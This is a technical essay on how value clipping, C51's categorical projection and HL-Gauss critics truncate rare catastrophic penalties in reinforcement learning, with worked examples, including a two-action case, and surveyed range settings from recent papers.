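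For small problems, Adamczyk and colleagues clip the table entry after each sampled update, so the size of the bias depends on the step size α. With fixed bounds of -10 and 10 and α = 0.01, a catastrophe would lower the estimate from -9.01 to -18.9, but the clip stops it at -10, and the estimate averages about -4.5 over time. At α = 0.0001, a catastrophe moves the estimate by only 0.1, so the clip rarely removes much, and the average stays close to -9.

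### Bounds estimated from data

Designers often don't know the lowest possible reward, or the range they calculate is too wide to be useful. If a penalty of -1000 can occur only once, at the end of an episode, the formula still gives a lower bound of -100,000 at γ = 0.99. Several methods therefore estimate the range from experience, which is risky when the lowest returns are rare.

Adamczyk's group derive tighter bounds from the critic's current estimates. Their lower bound for an action is its backup plus γ/(1 - γ) times the lowest expected TD error over all states and actions. For neural critics, they replace that minimum with the lowest value in the current batch. If one transition in a thousand is catastrophic, 77% of batches of 256 contain no catastrophe, so the lower bound reflects only ordinary errors. The theorem supporting this shortcut assumes that rewards change smoothly with the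 state and action, but the penalty for stepping off a cliff begins abruptly. However, when a transition ends the episode, their code sets both bounds to its reward, so a final penalty keeps its full size.

They also found that estimated bounds can cause lasting errors in the learned values. In some experiments, the program learned a model of the environment and calculated the bounds from it. When it kept the tightest bounds found so far, the values collapsed to incorrect ones, so the researchers used only the bounds from the current step. Clipping sped up learning in randomly generated mazes, but the rewards there were -1 for each step and -0.25 at the goal, so those experiments didn't test what happens to a rare, large penalty.

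In *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025) clip the critic's estimates before using them in the targets. Their agent trains on experience simulated by a learned model of its environment, where errors can accumulate and produce absurd values. The clipping bounds are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the simulated rewards, each divided by 1 - γ and smoothed over time. They chose percentiles because preliminary experiments showed occasional large outliers among the rewards, which would make a range based on the minimum and maximum extremely broad.

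A catastrophe penalty that makes up less than 1% of the rewards is an outlier of this kind, so the floor depends on ordinary rewards unrelated to the catastrophe. The method uses γ = 0.995, which multiplies the 1st percentile by 200. If ordinary rewards go down to -1, the floor is about -200, and the risky action that leads to a doomed state gets a value of about -1.0, which is still negative. If they go down only to 0, the floor is 0, the doomed state looks harmless, and the risky action gets a value of +0.99.

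Clipping does less damage close to the catastrophe. Kubo and colleagues add up five steps of simulated rewards before they use the critic's estimate, and they clip only that estimate. A penalty within those five steps keeps its full size if the learned model predicts it. States further away depend on the clipped estimate. They don't clip the critic's output when they use it to train the actor, because clipping would remove the gradient needed to bring an out-of-range value back.

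In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) gradually hand control from a working controller to a learned policy. One of their theorems requires the critic to have lower and upper limits. They suggest enforcing these by clipping the critic's output or adding a tanh layer. If rewards have no lower limit, they propose running several trajectories under the initial policy, basing the critic's lower limit on the lowest value the initial critic assigns along them, and refining that limit during training.

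An initial critic has learned little or nothing about catastrophes, and an untrained network often outputs values near zero. The trajectories may not include a catastrophe either, especially if a competent controller produces them. Refining the floor helps only if the program uses returns or unclipped targets, because the bounded critic's own estimates can never show that the floor is too high. A floor low enough for a large penalty also weakens the theorem's guarantee, because the theorem's limit on how often a rising critic value can switch control to the learned policy grows with the width of the range. The paper's experiments do not use the theorem, so they do not test this way of choosing a floor.

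### A ceiling without a floor

Practitioners often clip values to counter the critic's overestimation, and this requires only an upper limit. *B3C* (2025), a method for training several agents from recorded data, caps the critic's estimate of the next state's value at the highest return in the dataset and sets no lower limit. In the two-action example, such a cap would not change the doomed state's value of -1000.

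The output layer can do the same. Bolychev and colleagues mention an output of the form

v = M - |u|

where M is the highest possible return. This critic can't exceed M, but it can go as low as necessary, and its slope has the same size everywhere except at the very top. It therefore doesn't saturate near a catastrophic value. Their basic result about reaching a goal needs only this upper limit.

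A ceiling doesn't stop estimates from diverging downwards, for example after a faulty sensor reports an enormous loss. To guard against that as well, a designer can clip the targets at the lowest return the reward specification allows. In the two-action example this is -1000, and clipping there changes no genuine target.

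## How C51 truncates returns outside its range

A categorical critic estimates the probability of each return in a fixed set, and the agent uses the mean of this distribution as the action's value. The best-known categorical critic is C51, which *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) tested on Atari games. C51 avoids the main problem of the Huber loss, because it keeps gradients small without shrinking the influence of a rare catastrophe. But the designer must fix a lowest and a highest return in advance, and C51 moves any return outside that range to the nearest end. In the two-action example, this alone reverses the agent's choice.

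### One update, step by step

The 51 possible returns, called atoms, are evenly spaced from V_min to V_max. For Atari, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos set the range from -10 to 10, so the spacing is 20/50 = 0.4 and the atoms are -10, -9.6, -9.2 and so on up to 10. For each action the network outputs 51 raw numbers θ_i, and a softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(θ_i) / Σ e^(θ_j)

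The action's value is the mean, Σ z_i p_i, where z_i is the return at atom i. This mean can never leave the range.

To form a target after a reward r, C51 takes the return distribution of the action with the highest mean in the next state. It moves every atom z to r + γz, as an ordinary critic does with its single estimate. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the atom at 2 moves to 2.98. C51 then raises any resulting return below V_min to V_min and lowers any above V_max to V_max.

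The value 2.98 is inside the range but falls between the atoms at 2.8 and 3.2. C51 splits its probability between them according to distance, 55% to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2, which keeps the mean at 2.98. Doing this for all 51 shifted atoms gives the target probabilities m_i. The clamp and this splitting together make up the projection. If the episode has ended, there is no next state and all the probability goes to the reward itself.

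The loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction,

-Σ m_i log p_i

and its derivative with respect to θ_i is p_i - m_i, which always lies between -1 and 1. A penalty of -1000 therefore produces no larger a gradient at the network's raw outputs than a reward of 1 does. The average gradient is zero when each p_i equals the average m_i, so every outcome counts according to its frequency. With a range that reaches down to -1000, the critic's fixed point in the two-action example is the correct -9.01.

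Code copied from the pseudocode in the C51 paper loses probability when a return falls exactly on an atom. The pseudocode calculates each shifted return's position on the grid, b = (return - V_min)/spacing, and rounds b down to l and up to u. The lower atom receives the share u - b and the upper atom the share b - l. When a return falls exactly on an atom, b, l and u are equal, so both shares are zero. A catastrophic return clamped to V_min always falls exactly on the lowest atom, so its target is all zeros, the loss is zero, and the critic learns nothing from it. The formula in the paper's main text handles this case correctly, and *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* adds an explicit rule that a return exactly on an atom puts all its probability there.

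### The two-action example on the Atari range

The ordinary reward of +1 lies halfway between the atoms at 0.8 and 1.2, so each receives half of its probability. The catastrophe of -1000 becomes -10. After enough training the risky action's mean is

0.495 × 0.8 + 0.495 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (-10) = +0.89

and the critic rates it above the safe action, as a scalar critic with targets clipped to the same range does.

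The floor must meet the same condition as with clipped targets, so V_min has to be below -99. Widening the range without adding atoms also has a drawback. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the truncation bias of a narrow range from the quantisation bias of a wide one.

The critic learns the correct probability of the catastrophe, 1%, but not its size. A designer who knows the penalty could therefore replace -10 with -1000 when calculating the mean, which gives -9.01 again. This works only at the last step before the penalty, and only if no other outcome falls below -10. One step earlier, discounting moves the return from -10 to -9.9, and the projection puts a quarter of its probability on the atom at -9.6. Two steps earlier, only 56% of the catastrophe's probability remains on the atom at -10.

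### When different harms become the same

On this range, a loss of 50 and a loss of 1,000 produce identical targets, with all the probability on the lowest atom. The critic therefore cannot learn to tell them apart, however much data it trains on. If the agent has to choose between them, its choice depends on small errors in the network.

Indifference is not the worst result. Compare three actions:

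| Outcome of the action | True mean | Mean learned by C51 on [-10, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| -50 for certain | -50 | -10 |
| -1000 for certain | -1000 | -10 |
| -1000 with probability 0.9, otherwise +1 | -899.9 | -8.9 |

The agent prefers the gamble in the last row to a certain loss of 50, although the gamble ends in catastrophe nine times in ten. Because the agent treats every return below -10 as -10, any chance of an outcome above -10 makes an action look better than a certain loss of more than 10. When every option is bad, such an agent tends to take long shots.

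Ordinary returns can also reach the floor. In a cliff task with a reward of -1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state 12 steps from the goal is worth about -11.4. With a floor of -10, C51 estimates the value of walking on at almost exactly -10, the same as stepping off the cliff. Patterson and colleagues argued that a critic in this task only needs to put the values in the right order, but C51 can't do this if its floor is too high.

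### How the truncated value spreads to earlier states

C51 builds each state's target from the next state's distribution, so the truncated value passes back to states well before the catastrophe. Suppose a corridor leads to a state that is always followed by the penalty of -1000 at the next step. The table shows the values along the corridor for γ = 0.99, first with no other rewards and then with a reward of 1 for each step in the corridor.

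| Steps before the last state | True value, no other rewards | C51 | True value, +1 per step | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1000 | -10 | -1000 | -10 |
| 1 | -990 | -9.9 | -989 | -8.9 |
| 2 | -980.1 | -9.8 | -978.1 | -7.8 |
| 3 | -970.3 | -9.7 | -967.3 | -6.7 |
| 10 | -904.4 | -9.0 | -894.8 | +0.5 |

The clamp acts only in the last state here. C51 discounts correctly in the earlier states, but it starts from a hundredth of the real loss. If the corridor gives no reward, the values stay negative, and an agent with a safe alternative worth 0 still avoids the corridor. If each step gives a reward of 1, C51's estimate becomes positive ten steps before the last state, while the true value only becomes positive 239 steps before it.

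Negative rewards have the opposite effect. With a reward of -1 per step, the target one step earlier is -1 + 0.99 × (-10) = -10.9, which the clamp raises to -10 again. Every state in the corridor then has the same value, so the critic's values give the agent no signal of whether it is moving toward the catastrophe or away from it.

A wrong preference also distorts the values of earlier states. Suppose the agent passes through three states before choosing between the safe and the risky action. The best policy takes the safe action, so the true value of each earlier state is 0. C51 assigns the risky action a higher value and backs up its distribution, which gives the earlier states values of about 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86. If the agent could leave at the first state for a certain reward of 0.5, it would continue towards the risky action instead.

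### What the theory guarantees

*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) shows that the projection preserves the mean of a distribution inside the range, as in the split of 2.98 between 2.8 and 3.2. Rounding each return to the nearest atom would not preserve the mean. For example, a guaranteed return of 0.1 would become 0, so the critic would give it the same value as no return at all.

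If the projection preserves the mean inside the range, only the clamp can change the mean. Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use this to isolate a clipping error, the average amount by which the clamp changes the target. They study agents that maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted return, but the projection is the same. In the two-action example, the clipping error is 0.01 × 990 = 9.9, which is the whole gap between -9.01 and +0.89.

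Rowland and colleagues measure the error in the full distribution with the Cramér distance. Let F(x) be the probability of a return of at most x under one distribution, and F′(x) the same under another. The squared distance between them is

∫ (F(x) - F′(x))² dx

The projection picks the distribution on the atoms that is closest by this measure. Shifting and projecting repeatedly also brings any two sets of distributions closer together, so the process has a single end point. Suppose at most a probability q of the true returns lies outside the range, and by at most a distance D. The squared Cramér distance between the end point and the true distribution is then at most

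(spacing + 2q²D)/(1 - γ)

When all returns fall within C51's range, q is zero and a finer grid can make the critic's error arbitrarily small. Returns outside the range add error that depends on how probable they are and how far outside they lie.

The bound applies to the distance between distributions, though, so it can be small even when the mean is badly wrong. In the two-action example, q is 0.01 and D is 990, so 2q²D is about 0.2, half the atom spacing of 0.4. There is no next state, so γ has no effect and the bound is about 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The actual squared distance is about 0.2. About half of it comes from moving the catastrophe by 990, which changes the mean by 9.9. The rest comes from splitting the +1 between the atoms 0.2 above and below it, which doesn't change the mean.

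This is because the Cramér distance squares the catastrophe's probability q, whereas the error in the mean is proportional to q. A catastrophe ten times rarer and ten times worse would shift the mean by about the same amount but contribute only a tenth as much to the squared distance. The bound on the squared distance also gives a bound on the error in the mean, because the difference between two means is at most the square root of the product of the squared distance and the width of the interval containing all the returns. With an interval from -1000 to 1000, this allows an error of up to about 35, so the bound does not exclude a reversed choice.

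Rowland and colleagues also prove two convergence results for critics that store a separate distribution for each state and action. These critics update by mixing a little of the target into the current distribution,

p ← (1 - α)p + αm

When the policy is fixed, such a critic converges to the end point of the projected process even if the returns don't fit the range. In the two-action example, it therefore converges to +0.89. When the agent also improves its policy, the critic leads to the best policy under the further assumptions that there is only one best policy and that every target lies inside the range before projection. The two-action example on the Atari range violates the second assumption, and the resulting policy is wrong.

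Rowland and colleagues left open whether the same holds for gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss, which C51 uses. Kaya and colleagues cite later work on the convergence of such updates. Both kinds of update have the same fixed point in the example, so the question doesn't affect it.

A range that includes every possible return removes the bias but not the noise. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) compares an ordinary critic and a categorical critic given the same experience. When both use tables, and the categorical critic uses mixture updates and a wide enough range, its mean equals the ordinary critic's estimate after every update. Its estimate for the risky action would therefore fluctuate around -9.01 as much as the ordinary critic's, and it needs an equally small step size to be reliable.

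### Why similar clipping made DQN worse

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos knew that their range changed the problem. They described the clamp as a way to build an assumption into the agent, since it treats all extreme returns as equivalent. They found it surprising that similar value clipping in DQN significantly lowered performance in most games, but they gave no scores for this test and did not explain the result.

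C51's median score over 57 Atari games was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN. On the five games used for tuning, more atoms always helped, from 5 up to 51. C51 also did well on two games where rewards are rare, and Bellemare et al. suggested that distributions pass information about rare events back more effectively. This is encouraging for learning the probability of a catastrophe, but the experiments didn't test learning its size. Training followed DQN in limiting rewards to between -1 and 1, so the rare rewards fitted easily into C51's range.

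The truncation in these games also happened mostly at the top. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, ten times V_max, while many games have few or no negative rewards. In Space Invaders no return is negative, and the trained critic assigned negative returns almost no probability. The results mostly reflect clamping at the top, which makes good and excellent futures look the same, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a lower bound.

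Clipping harms DQN but apparently spares C51, possibly because C51 clamps each atom separately, whereas a clipped DQN first averages over the next state's possible returns. Suppose two actions both bring a reward of 1 but lead to different next states. The agent loses the game, with a return of 0, 5% of the time from the first state and 1% of the time from the second. All other returns are above 10 and are clipped to 10, so both methods value the two states at 9.5 and 9.9. One step earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99, DQN's targets are 10.4 and 10.8. Clipping turns both into 10, so the two actions get the same target. C51 keeps the probability of losing on a separate atom, so it values the actions at 9.55 and 9.91.

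This fits what Bellemare, Dabney and Munos saw in Space Invaders, where the critic represented losing and surviving as separate outcomes instead of averaging them. The idea that this effect explains DQN's lower scores is conjecture, and one of their results is evidence against it being the whole explanation. They also tried a critic with two atoms and one adjustable probability, which clips the average target as a clipped DQN would but trains with cross-entropy. It beat ordinary DQN in three of the five tuning games, so clipping an average is not always harmful, and the loss or the output layer may matter more.

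Another conjecture is that the DQN test clipped the network's output as well as the targets. An estimate outside the range would then have had a gradient of zero and could have stayed there.

Alternatively, the clamp may hurt C51 while other advantages hide the damage. The comparison pairs clipped DQN with unclipped DQN, and C51 with ordinary DQN, but it doesn't include C51 with a much wider range and the same spacing. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos chose ±10 after preliminary experiments, which suggests that it beat the other ranges they tried, but with the number of atoms fixed, a wider range also means a coarser grid. Lyle and colleagues showed that when values are stored in a table and the range is wide enough, the categorical and ordinary means are identical, so C51's advantage on Atari has to come from the neural network, the loss or the clamp itself.

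Clamping remains unsafe for a catastrophe penalty under all of these explanations. Keeping atoms separate preserves the probability that a return reaches the floor, but choosing correctly between the two actions in the example requires knowing how far returns fall below it.

### The clamp in 2026

Designers still use this projection, usually with a range calculated from the rewards. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a C51 critic among its comparisons and sets V_min for each task to

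-(1 - γ^T)/(1 - γ)

where T is the length of an episode. This is the return of an agent that receives -1 at every step until time runs out. At γ = 0.99 and T = 100 it is about -63, so if someone added a collision penalty of -1000 and kept the formula, the critic would count a collision as -63.

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes VAN-Flow, a method that learns from recorded data. Its critic has 101 atoms, and its projection first clips values to the range from V_min to V_max. The method rescales all rewards to -1 or 0, and with its usual γ of 0.995 it sets the range from -200 to 0. Every true return falls within this range, so the clip only removes impossible values. A collision penalty of -1000 would count as -200, which is also the value of never reaching the goal, so a robot with no prospect of reaching the goal would have no reason to avoid a collision.

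The clamp can do serious damage even without a catastrophe. In one of the paper's tests, raising V_min from -200 to -100 lowered the success rate from 94.6% to 0 on a maze task and from 98.6% to 0 on a puzzle task. At -170, the rates were 94.4% and 81.1%. The paper attributes the failure to clipped targets, and a short calculation makes this plausible. With a reward of -1 per step, a state's discounted value reaches -100 when the goal is about 138 steps away. A critic with a floor of -100 gives all states farther away the same value, so it can't guide the agent there. With a floor of -170, the agent loses this guidance only beyond about 378 steps.

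VAN-Flow also chooses actions more cautiously than C51 by weighting low returns more heavily than their probability, but this can't make up for a range whose lower limit is too high. At the default setting, the exact form of its rule roughly triples the weight of the worst 1% of outcomes. In the two-action example, this rule values the risky action at about +0.5 on C51's range, still above the safe action, and at about -29 on a range that reaches -1000.

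## Choosing the range and number of bins

The lower bound of a categorical critic's range must be at or below the worst return that the rewards allow. A designer can easily calculate that return, but it is harder to judge how much precision the critic loses on ordinary returns when its range extends that far down.

### From the worst return to the floor

The calculation should start from the reward specification, because early training data rarely contain a catastrophe. It should also account for whether the agent receives the penalty once or at every step from then on, which can change the worst return a hundredfold at γ = 0.99. In the two-action example, the worst return is -1000. A slightly lower floor, such as -1010, covers that return and also keeps the penalty off the lowest atom, where code copied from C51's pseudocode would lose its probability.

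The highest possible return determines the upper limit in the same way. Many programs use a symmetric range instead, which wastes almost half the atoms if returns go down to -1000 but never rise above 10.

The penalty largely determines the width of the range, so a penalty far above the required minimum of g(1 - p)/p makes the range needlessly wide. At that minimum, a range about g/p wide covers a single decision. The critic then needs about 1/p atoms to keep them no further apart than the gain g, which means 100 atoms for a risk of one in a hundred and 1,000 for one in a thousand.

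### What the width costs

With 51 atoms from -1000 to 10, the spacing is 1010/50 = 20.2, about fifty times the spacing C51 used for Atari. The two highest atoms are at -10.2 and 10, so rewards of 0 and +1 both fall between them. The projection preserves the mean by splitting the probability between these two atoms, placing 50.5% on the atom at 10 for a reward of 0 and 55.4% for a reward of +1. The critic can represent the difference between the two rewards, but only as a shift of about five percentage points.

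Small errors in the probabilities now have large effects. If the critic wrongly assigns a probability of 0.001 to the atom at -1000, its estimate falls by about 1. An action that always gives the ordinary reward of 1 would then seem no better than one that gives no reward. On the Atari range, the same error would lower the estimate by only about 0.01.

Adding atoms only partly solves this problem. A critic with 2,526 atoms would have the Atari spacing of 0.4 over the whole range, but its lowest atom would still be at -1000, so an error of 0.001 in that atom's probability would still shift the estimated value by 1.

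Such errors are common early in training. A new network usually gives all atoms similar probabilities, so it values every action near the middle of the range, here -495. Suppose a critic with one adjustable number per atom learns the value of the safe action, whose return is always 0. The gradient that removes probability from a wrong atom is only as large as the probability left there, so it shrinks as training proceeds. At a step size of 0.1, the estimate needs about 10,000 updates to come within 1 of zero, compared with about 1,000 on a range from -100 to 10. A designer can avoid most of these updates by setting the initial biases of the output layer so that nearly all the probability starts near the ordinary returns. The critic can still learn a catastrophe quickly, because the gradient that adds missing probability is large.

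### HL-Gauss

C51 builds its target by shifting and projecting the whole distribution of the next state's returns. Many recent categorical critics instead use HL-Gauss, short for Gaussian histogram loss, which starts from a single number, the ordinary TD target y = r + γV(s′). HL-Gauss spreads this number over nearby bins in the shape of a normal distribution and trains the critic on the result with cross-entropy. Imani and White proposed the loss for regression in 2018, and Farebrother and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning in 2024.

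HL-Gauss divides the range into k bins of width w = (V_max - V_min)/k. If bin i runs from l_i to u_i, its target probability is

c_i = [Φ((u_i - y)/σ) - Φ((l_i - y)/σ)] / Z

Z = Φ((V_max - y)/σ) - Φ((V_min - y)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σ sets the amount of smoothing, usually 0.75w. Z is the share of the normal curve that lies inside the range, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The critic's estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

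*D2 Actor Critic* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares C51 with two-hot encoding, a simpler method that splits a single number between the two nearest atoms. C51 projects each possible return and then adds up the results, whereas two-hot encoding averages the returns first and projects only the average. HL-Gauss also averages first. Suppose the range is -10 to 10, the reward is -2, γ is 0.99, and the next state's return is equally likely to be +10 or -10. C51 raises the lower outcome from -11.9 to -10, which gives a mean of -1.05. Averaging first gives the correct mean of -2. It doesn't help with the catastrophe penalty, because the reward of -1000 enters the target directly.

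*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* describes the two biases of HL-Gauss. The truncation bias is the gap between the target and the mean of its encoded version, and it arises when part of the normal curve lies outside the range. Before the division into bins, it equals

σ × [φ((V_min - y)/σ) - φ((V_max - y)/σ)] / Z

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a target exactly on the floor, half the curve is missing and the formula gives an inward shift of about 0.8σ, or 0.6w at the usual smoothing. Using bin centres raises the shift to about 0.69w.

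The quantisation bias arises because the critic treats every value in a bin as if it were at the centre. This can misplace a value by up to w/2, but smoothing makes most of the errors cancel. For a target well inside the range, the remaining bias is at most about

(w/π) × e^(-2π²σ²/w²)

which is five millionths of a bin width at σ = 0.75w. At σ = 0.25w it is 9% of a bin width. A designer who widens the range therefore has to increase σ in proportion.

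On a wide range, the truncation bias does more harm at the top than at the bottom. With 51 bins from -1000 to 10, w is 19.8 and σ is 14.9. A target of -1000 shifts to about -986, which hardly matters. But ordinary returns near 0 are less than one σ from the ceiling, so they shift downwards, and bootstrapping repeats the shift at every step. If the reward is always 0, the true value is 0, but at γ = 0.99 the critic's estimate converges to about -28. Raising V_max from 10 to 75 brings the estimate within 0.05 of zero. Both ends of the range therefore need to be four or five σ beyond the most extreme returns.

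### When the target is far outside the range

C51 moves a return of -1000 to V_min, however far away V_min is. The HL-Gauss formula has no such step. If y is far below V_min, every Φ in the formula is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The differences and Z are then all zero, so each c_i becomes 0/0.

In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the target is about 5.5σ outside the range. With 51 bins from -10 to 10, it happens for any target below about -11.6. The result of 0/0 is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the loss to the gradient. One catastrophe can therefore turn all the critic's parameters into NaN in a single update.

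A crash of this kind is at least easy to notice. Adding a tiny constant to Z prevents the crash, but the target probabilities for the catastrophe are then all zero. This makes the loss zero, so the critic learns nothing from the event while training continues normally. Clamping y to the range before encoding it avoids both failures but truncates the target, as C51 does. If the range should include every return, the safest response to a target outside it is to stop the program and report the error.

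### Ranges for robots

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots with a C51-style critic. They found that it helped on most tasks but added two settings, V_min and V_max, which were not especially difficult to tune. Their released code includes settings for three main collections of tasks: MuJoCo Playground, IsaacLab and HumanoidBench. The last column of the table shows what a critic with each range would learn for the risky action in the two-action example.

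| Tasks | Range | Atoms | Spacing | Risky action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo Playground, default | ±10 | 101 | 0.2 | +0.89 |
| IsaacLab, default | ±10 | 251 | 0.08 | +0.89 |
| IsaacLab, lifting a cube or opening a drawer | ±50 | 251 | 0.4 | +0.49 |
| HumanoidBench, default | ±250 | 101 | 5 | -1.51 |
| IsaacLab, turning a cube in the hand | ±500 | 251 | 4 | -4.01 |
| HumanoidBench, push, maze and truck | ±1,000 | 101 | 20 | -9.01 |
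| HumanoidBench, reach and basketball | ±2,000 | 101 | 40 | -9.01 |
| HumanoidBench, package | ±10,000 | 101 | 200 | -9.01 |

The ranges differ by a factor of a thousand, so no default is safe to reuse on a different task. Other projects still copy the defaults. RoboVerse's *fast td3* page lists ±250, and UniLab, which follows the original code, lists ±10, both with 101 atoms.

A penalty's weight in a settings file can also differ from the reward that the critic receives. If a simulator multiplies every reward by a time step of 0.02 seconds, a termination penalty with a weight of -200 becomes -4. That fits within a range of ±10, but -200 wouldn't. The designer should therefore calculate the range from the rewards that the training code stores.

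A tuned range can become too narrow if the rewards change later, as in the pushing task of *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Seo and colleagues found that rewards tuned for PPO made one robot move its arms abruptly under FastTD3. They strengthened the penalties to get a smoother walk, and stronger penalties can lower the worst return.

How much a wide range hurts in practice is uncertain. In *FastDSAC*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied only the range of a C51 critic on the HumanoidBench basketball task. The narrowest range did best, and wider ones did noticeably worse. The experiment covered only one task, and the paper argues for a critic without a fixed range. Still, the result contradicts the idea that a designer can choose an enormous range without hurting performance.

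Zhang and colleagues got more encouraging results with widely spaced atoms. Their method, D2AC, uses 201 atoms from -1000 to 1000 for the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a γ of 0.99, discounted returns lie between 0 and 100. Only about 11 of the atoms fall in that range, and the spacing of 10 is ten times the largest reward. D2AC nevertheless reached higher final scores than the other model-free methods on all 12 tasks. In a separate task where an animal avoids a predator, the rewards were +1 for reaching the goal and -1 for being caught, and the atoms were 2 apart. The agent still survived 87% of the episodes.

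A critic can therefore learn useful distinctions much smaller than the spacing between its atoms. But these experiments didn't compare different ranges, so D2AC might have done even better with a narrower one. They also included no rare catastrophe, so the critic didn't have to learn a small probability on a distant atom accurately.

Zhang and colleagues call the range the most critical setting to adapt to each family of tasks. For robot manipulation with sparse rewards, they use -50 to 0, again with γ = 0.99. If each step without success gives a reward of -1, as in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the lowest possible return is -100. As with VAN-Flow's raised floors, the critic could then no longer assign different values to distant states, in this case those more than about 69 steps from the goal. This may be harmless in short episodes.

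### Normalising the rewards instead

Another approach keeps the range fixed and rescales the rewards to fit it. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SimbaV2, a method for continuous control, as having a categorical critic with a fixed range. Seo and colleagues suggest adding SimbaV2's reward normalisation to FastTD3 to reduce tuning.

Dividing all rewards by one number leaves the same trade-off between width and precision. Suppose the range is ±10 with 101 atoms, which are therefore 0.2 apart. To fit a penalty of -1,000, the program has to divide the rewards by 100, which turns the ordinary +1 into 0.01. That is a twentieth of the spacing, the same fraction as on an unscaled range of ±1,000.

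If a program estimates the divisor from experience and has seen only ordinary rewards, the divisor is too small for the first catastrophe, and the critic truncates the catastrophic return. If the divisor then increases sharply, every value the critic has already learned is on the wrong scale. A designer who knows the worst return can avoid both problems by calculating a fixed divisor before training.

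### Critics for language models

Categorical critics have also been used to train language models, where returns often have a very narrow range. *Start Classifying* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of a partly written solution is the probability that its final answer will be correct, so it lies between 0 and 1.

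The critic used HL-Gauss with 101 bins from -0.1 to 1.1. Without the extra 0.1 at each end, half the normal curve for a target of exactly 0 or 1 would fall outside the range. With σ at 0.009, this margin is about 11σ, which is more than enough.

Replacing PPO's scalar critic with this HL-Gauss critic raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 15.9% to 18.7%. Putting all the target's probability in one bin gave 14.9%, and splitting it between two neighbouring bins gave 17.6%, so smoothing seems to help. Smoothing more, with σ at two bin widths, lowered accuracy to 16.5%. The scalar critic was too optimistic about solutions that were likely to fail. For solutions with less than an even chance of success, its Brier score, a squared-error measure for probability forecasts, was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for HL-Gauss.

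This is good evidence that a categorical critic can learn low values more accurately, as long as they lie within its range. But if a designer adds a penalty of -1 for running a dangerous command, the target is 0.9, or 100σ, below the bottom of the range, and the formula gives 0/0 unless the code clamps the target. With clamping, the critic treats the dangerous command as hardly worse than a wrong answer. As with PPO's value clipping, the harm is greatest in earlier states.

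For tasks with other rewards, *Start Classifying* widened the range to -1.1 to 1.1 or -1.1 to 2.2 but kept σ at 0.009, so σ was only 0.28w in the widest range. That is tolerable, but keeping σ fixed would not work if the range had to include a large penalty. With 101 bins from -1000 to 1.1, each bin is 9.9 wide, and rewards of 0 and 1 both fall in the top one. At σ = 0.009, right and wrong answers would have identical targets, so the critic could no longer help the model to solve problems.

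### Learning the range with DySEL

*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) introduced Dynamic Support Endpoint Learning (DySEL), which adjusts the range of an HL-Gauss critic during training. DySEL is based on an upper bound on the squared error of the critic's value. One part of the bound grows with the mismatch between the target and predicted distributions, multiplied by M², where M is the larger of |V_min| and |V_max|. The other part comes from truncation bias. Narrowing the range reduces the first part but increases the second.

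DySEL turns this into a loss with three terms:

αM + (1/α) × cross-entropy + λ[(1 - Z) - ε]

The first term favours a narrow range. The last term penalises 1 - Z, the share of the target's normal curve outside the range, when it exceeds a tolerance ε of 0.005. A second network outputs V_min and V_max and learns to reduce the total loss. During training, the program raises the weight λ when too much of the targets' probability lies outside the range, and lowers it otherwise. The designer chooses α, which sets the balance between width and fit.

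The experiments compared DySEL, which learns its range starting from ±10, with HL-Gauss on a fixed range of ±100. Both methods used 128 bins and were tested on 11 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. After three million steps, they performed similarly on most tasks, and DySEL did clearly better on some humanoid tasks. When HL-Gauss was given the final range that DySEL had learned, it improved on two of the four tasks tested. On the other two, where the learned range had grown gradually, DySEL matched or beat HL-Gauss. Returns get larger as a policy improves, so bins that cover the range needed at the end of training can be too coarse at the start.

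These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose α separately for each task, using the same runs they then reported, and they acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic. All rewards were between 0 and 1, so the lower half of the fixed range was useless. The comparison didn't include the obvious alternative of a range from slightly below 0 to slightly above 100, which would have nearly doubled the precision with the same number of bins.

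DySEL can't extend its range in advance to cover a catastrophe the agent has not yet experienced. Its loss depends only on observed targets, and until one of them is very negative, the width term keeps the lower bound close to ordinary returns.

DySEL would also respond badly to the first catastrophe. With a range of ±10, a target of -1000 produces the 0/0 error. If the code guards against that, 1 - Z is at its maximum of 1, and moving the floor from -10 to -11 leaves it there. The gradient with respect to the floor is therefore zero, however large λ is. DySEL can follow targets that drift past the edge gradually, because part of their normal curve is still inside the range, but a target far outside the range gives it no useful gradient.

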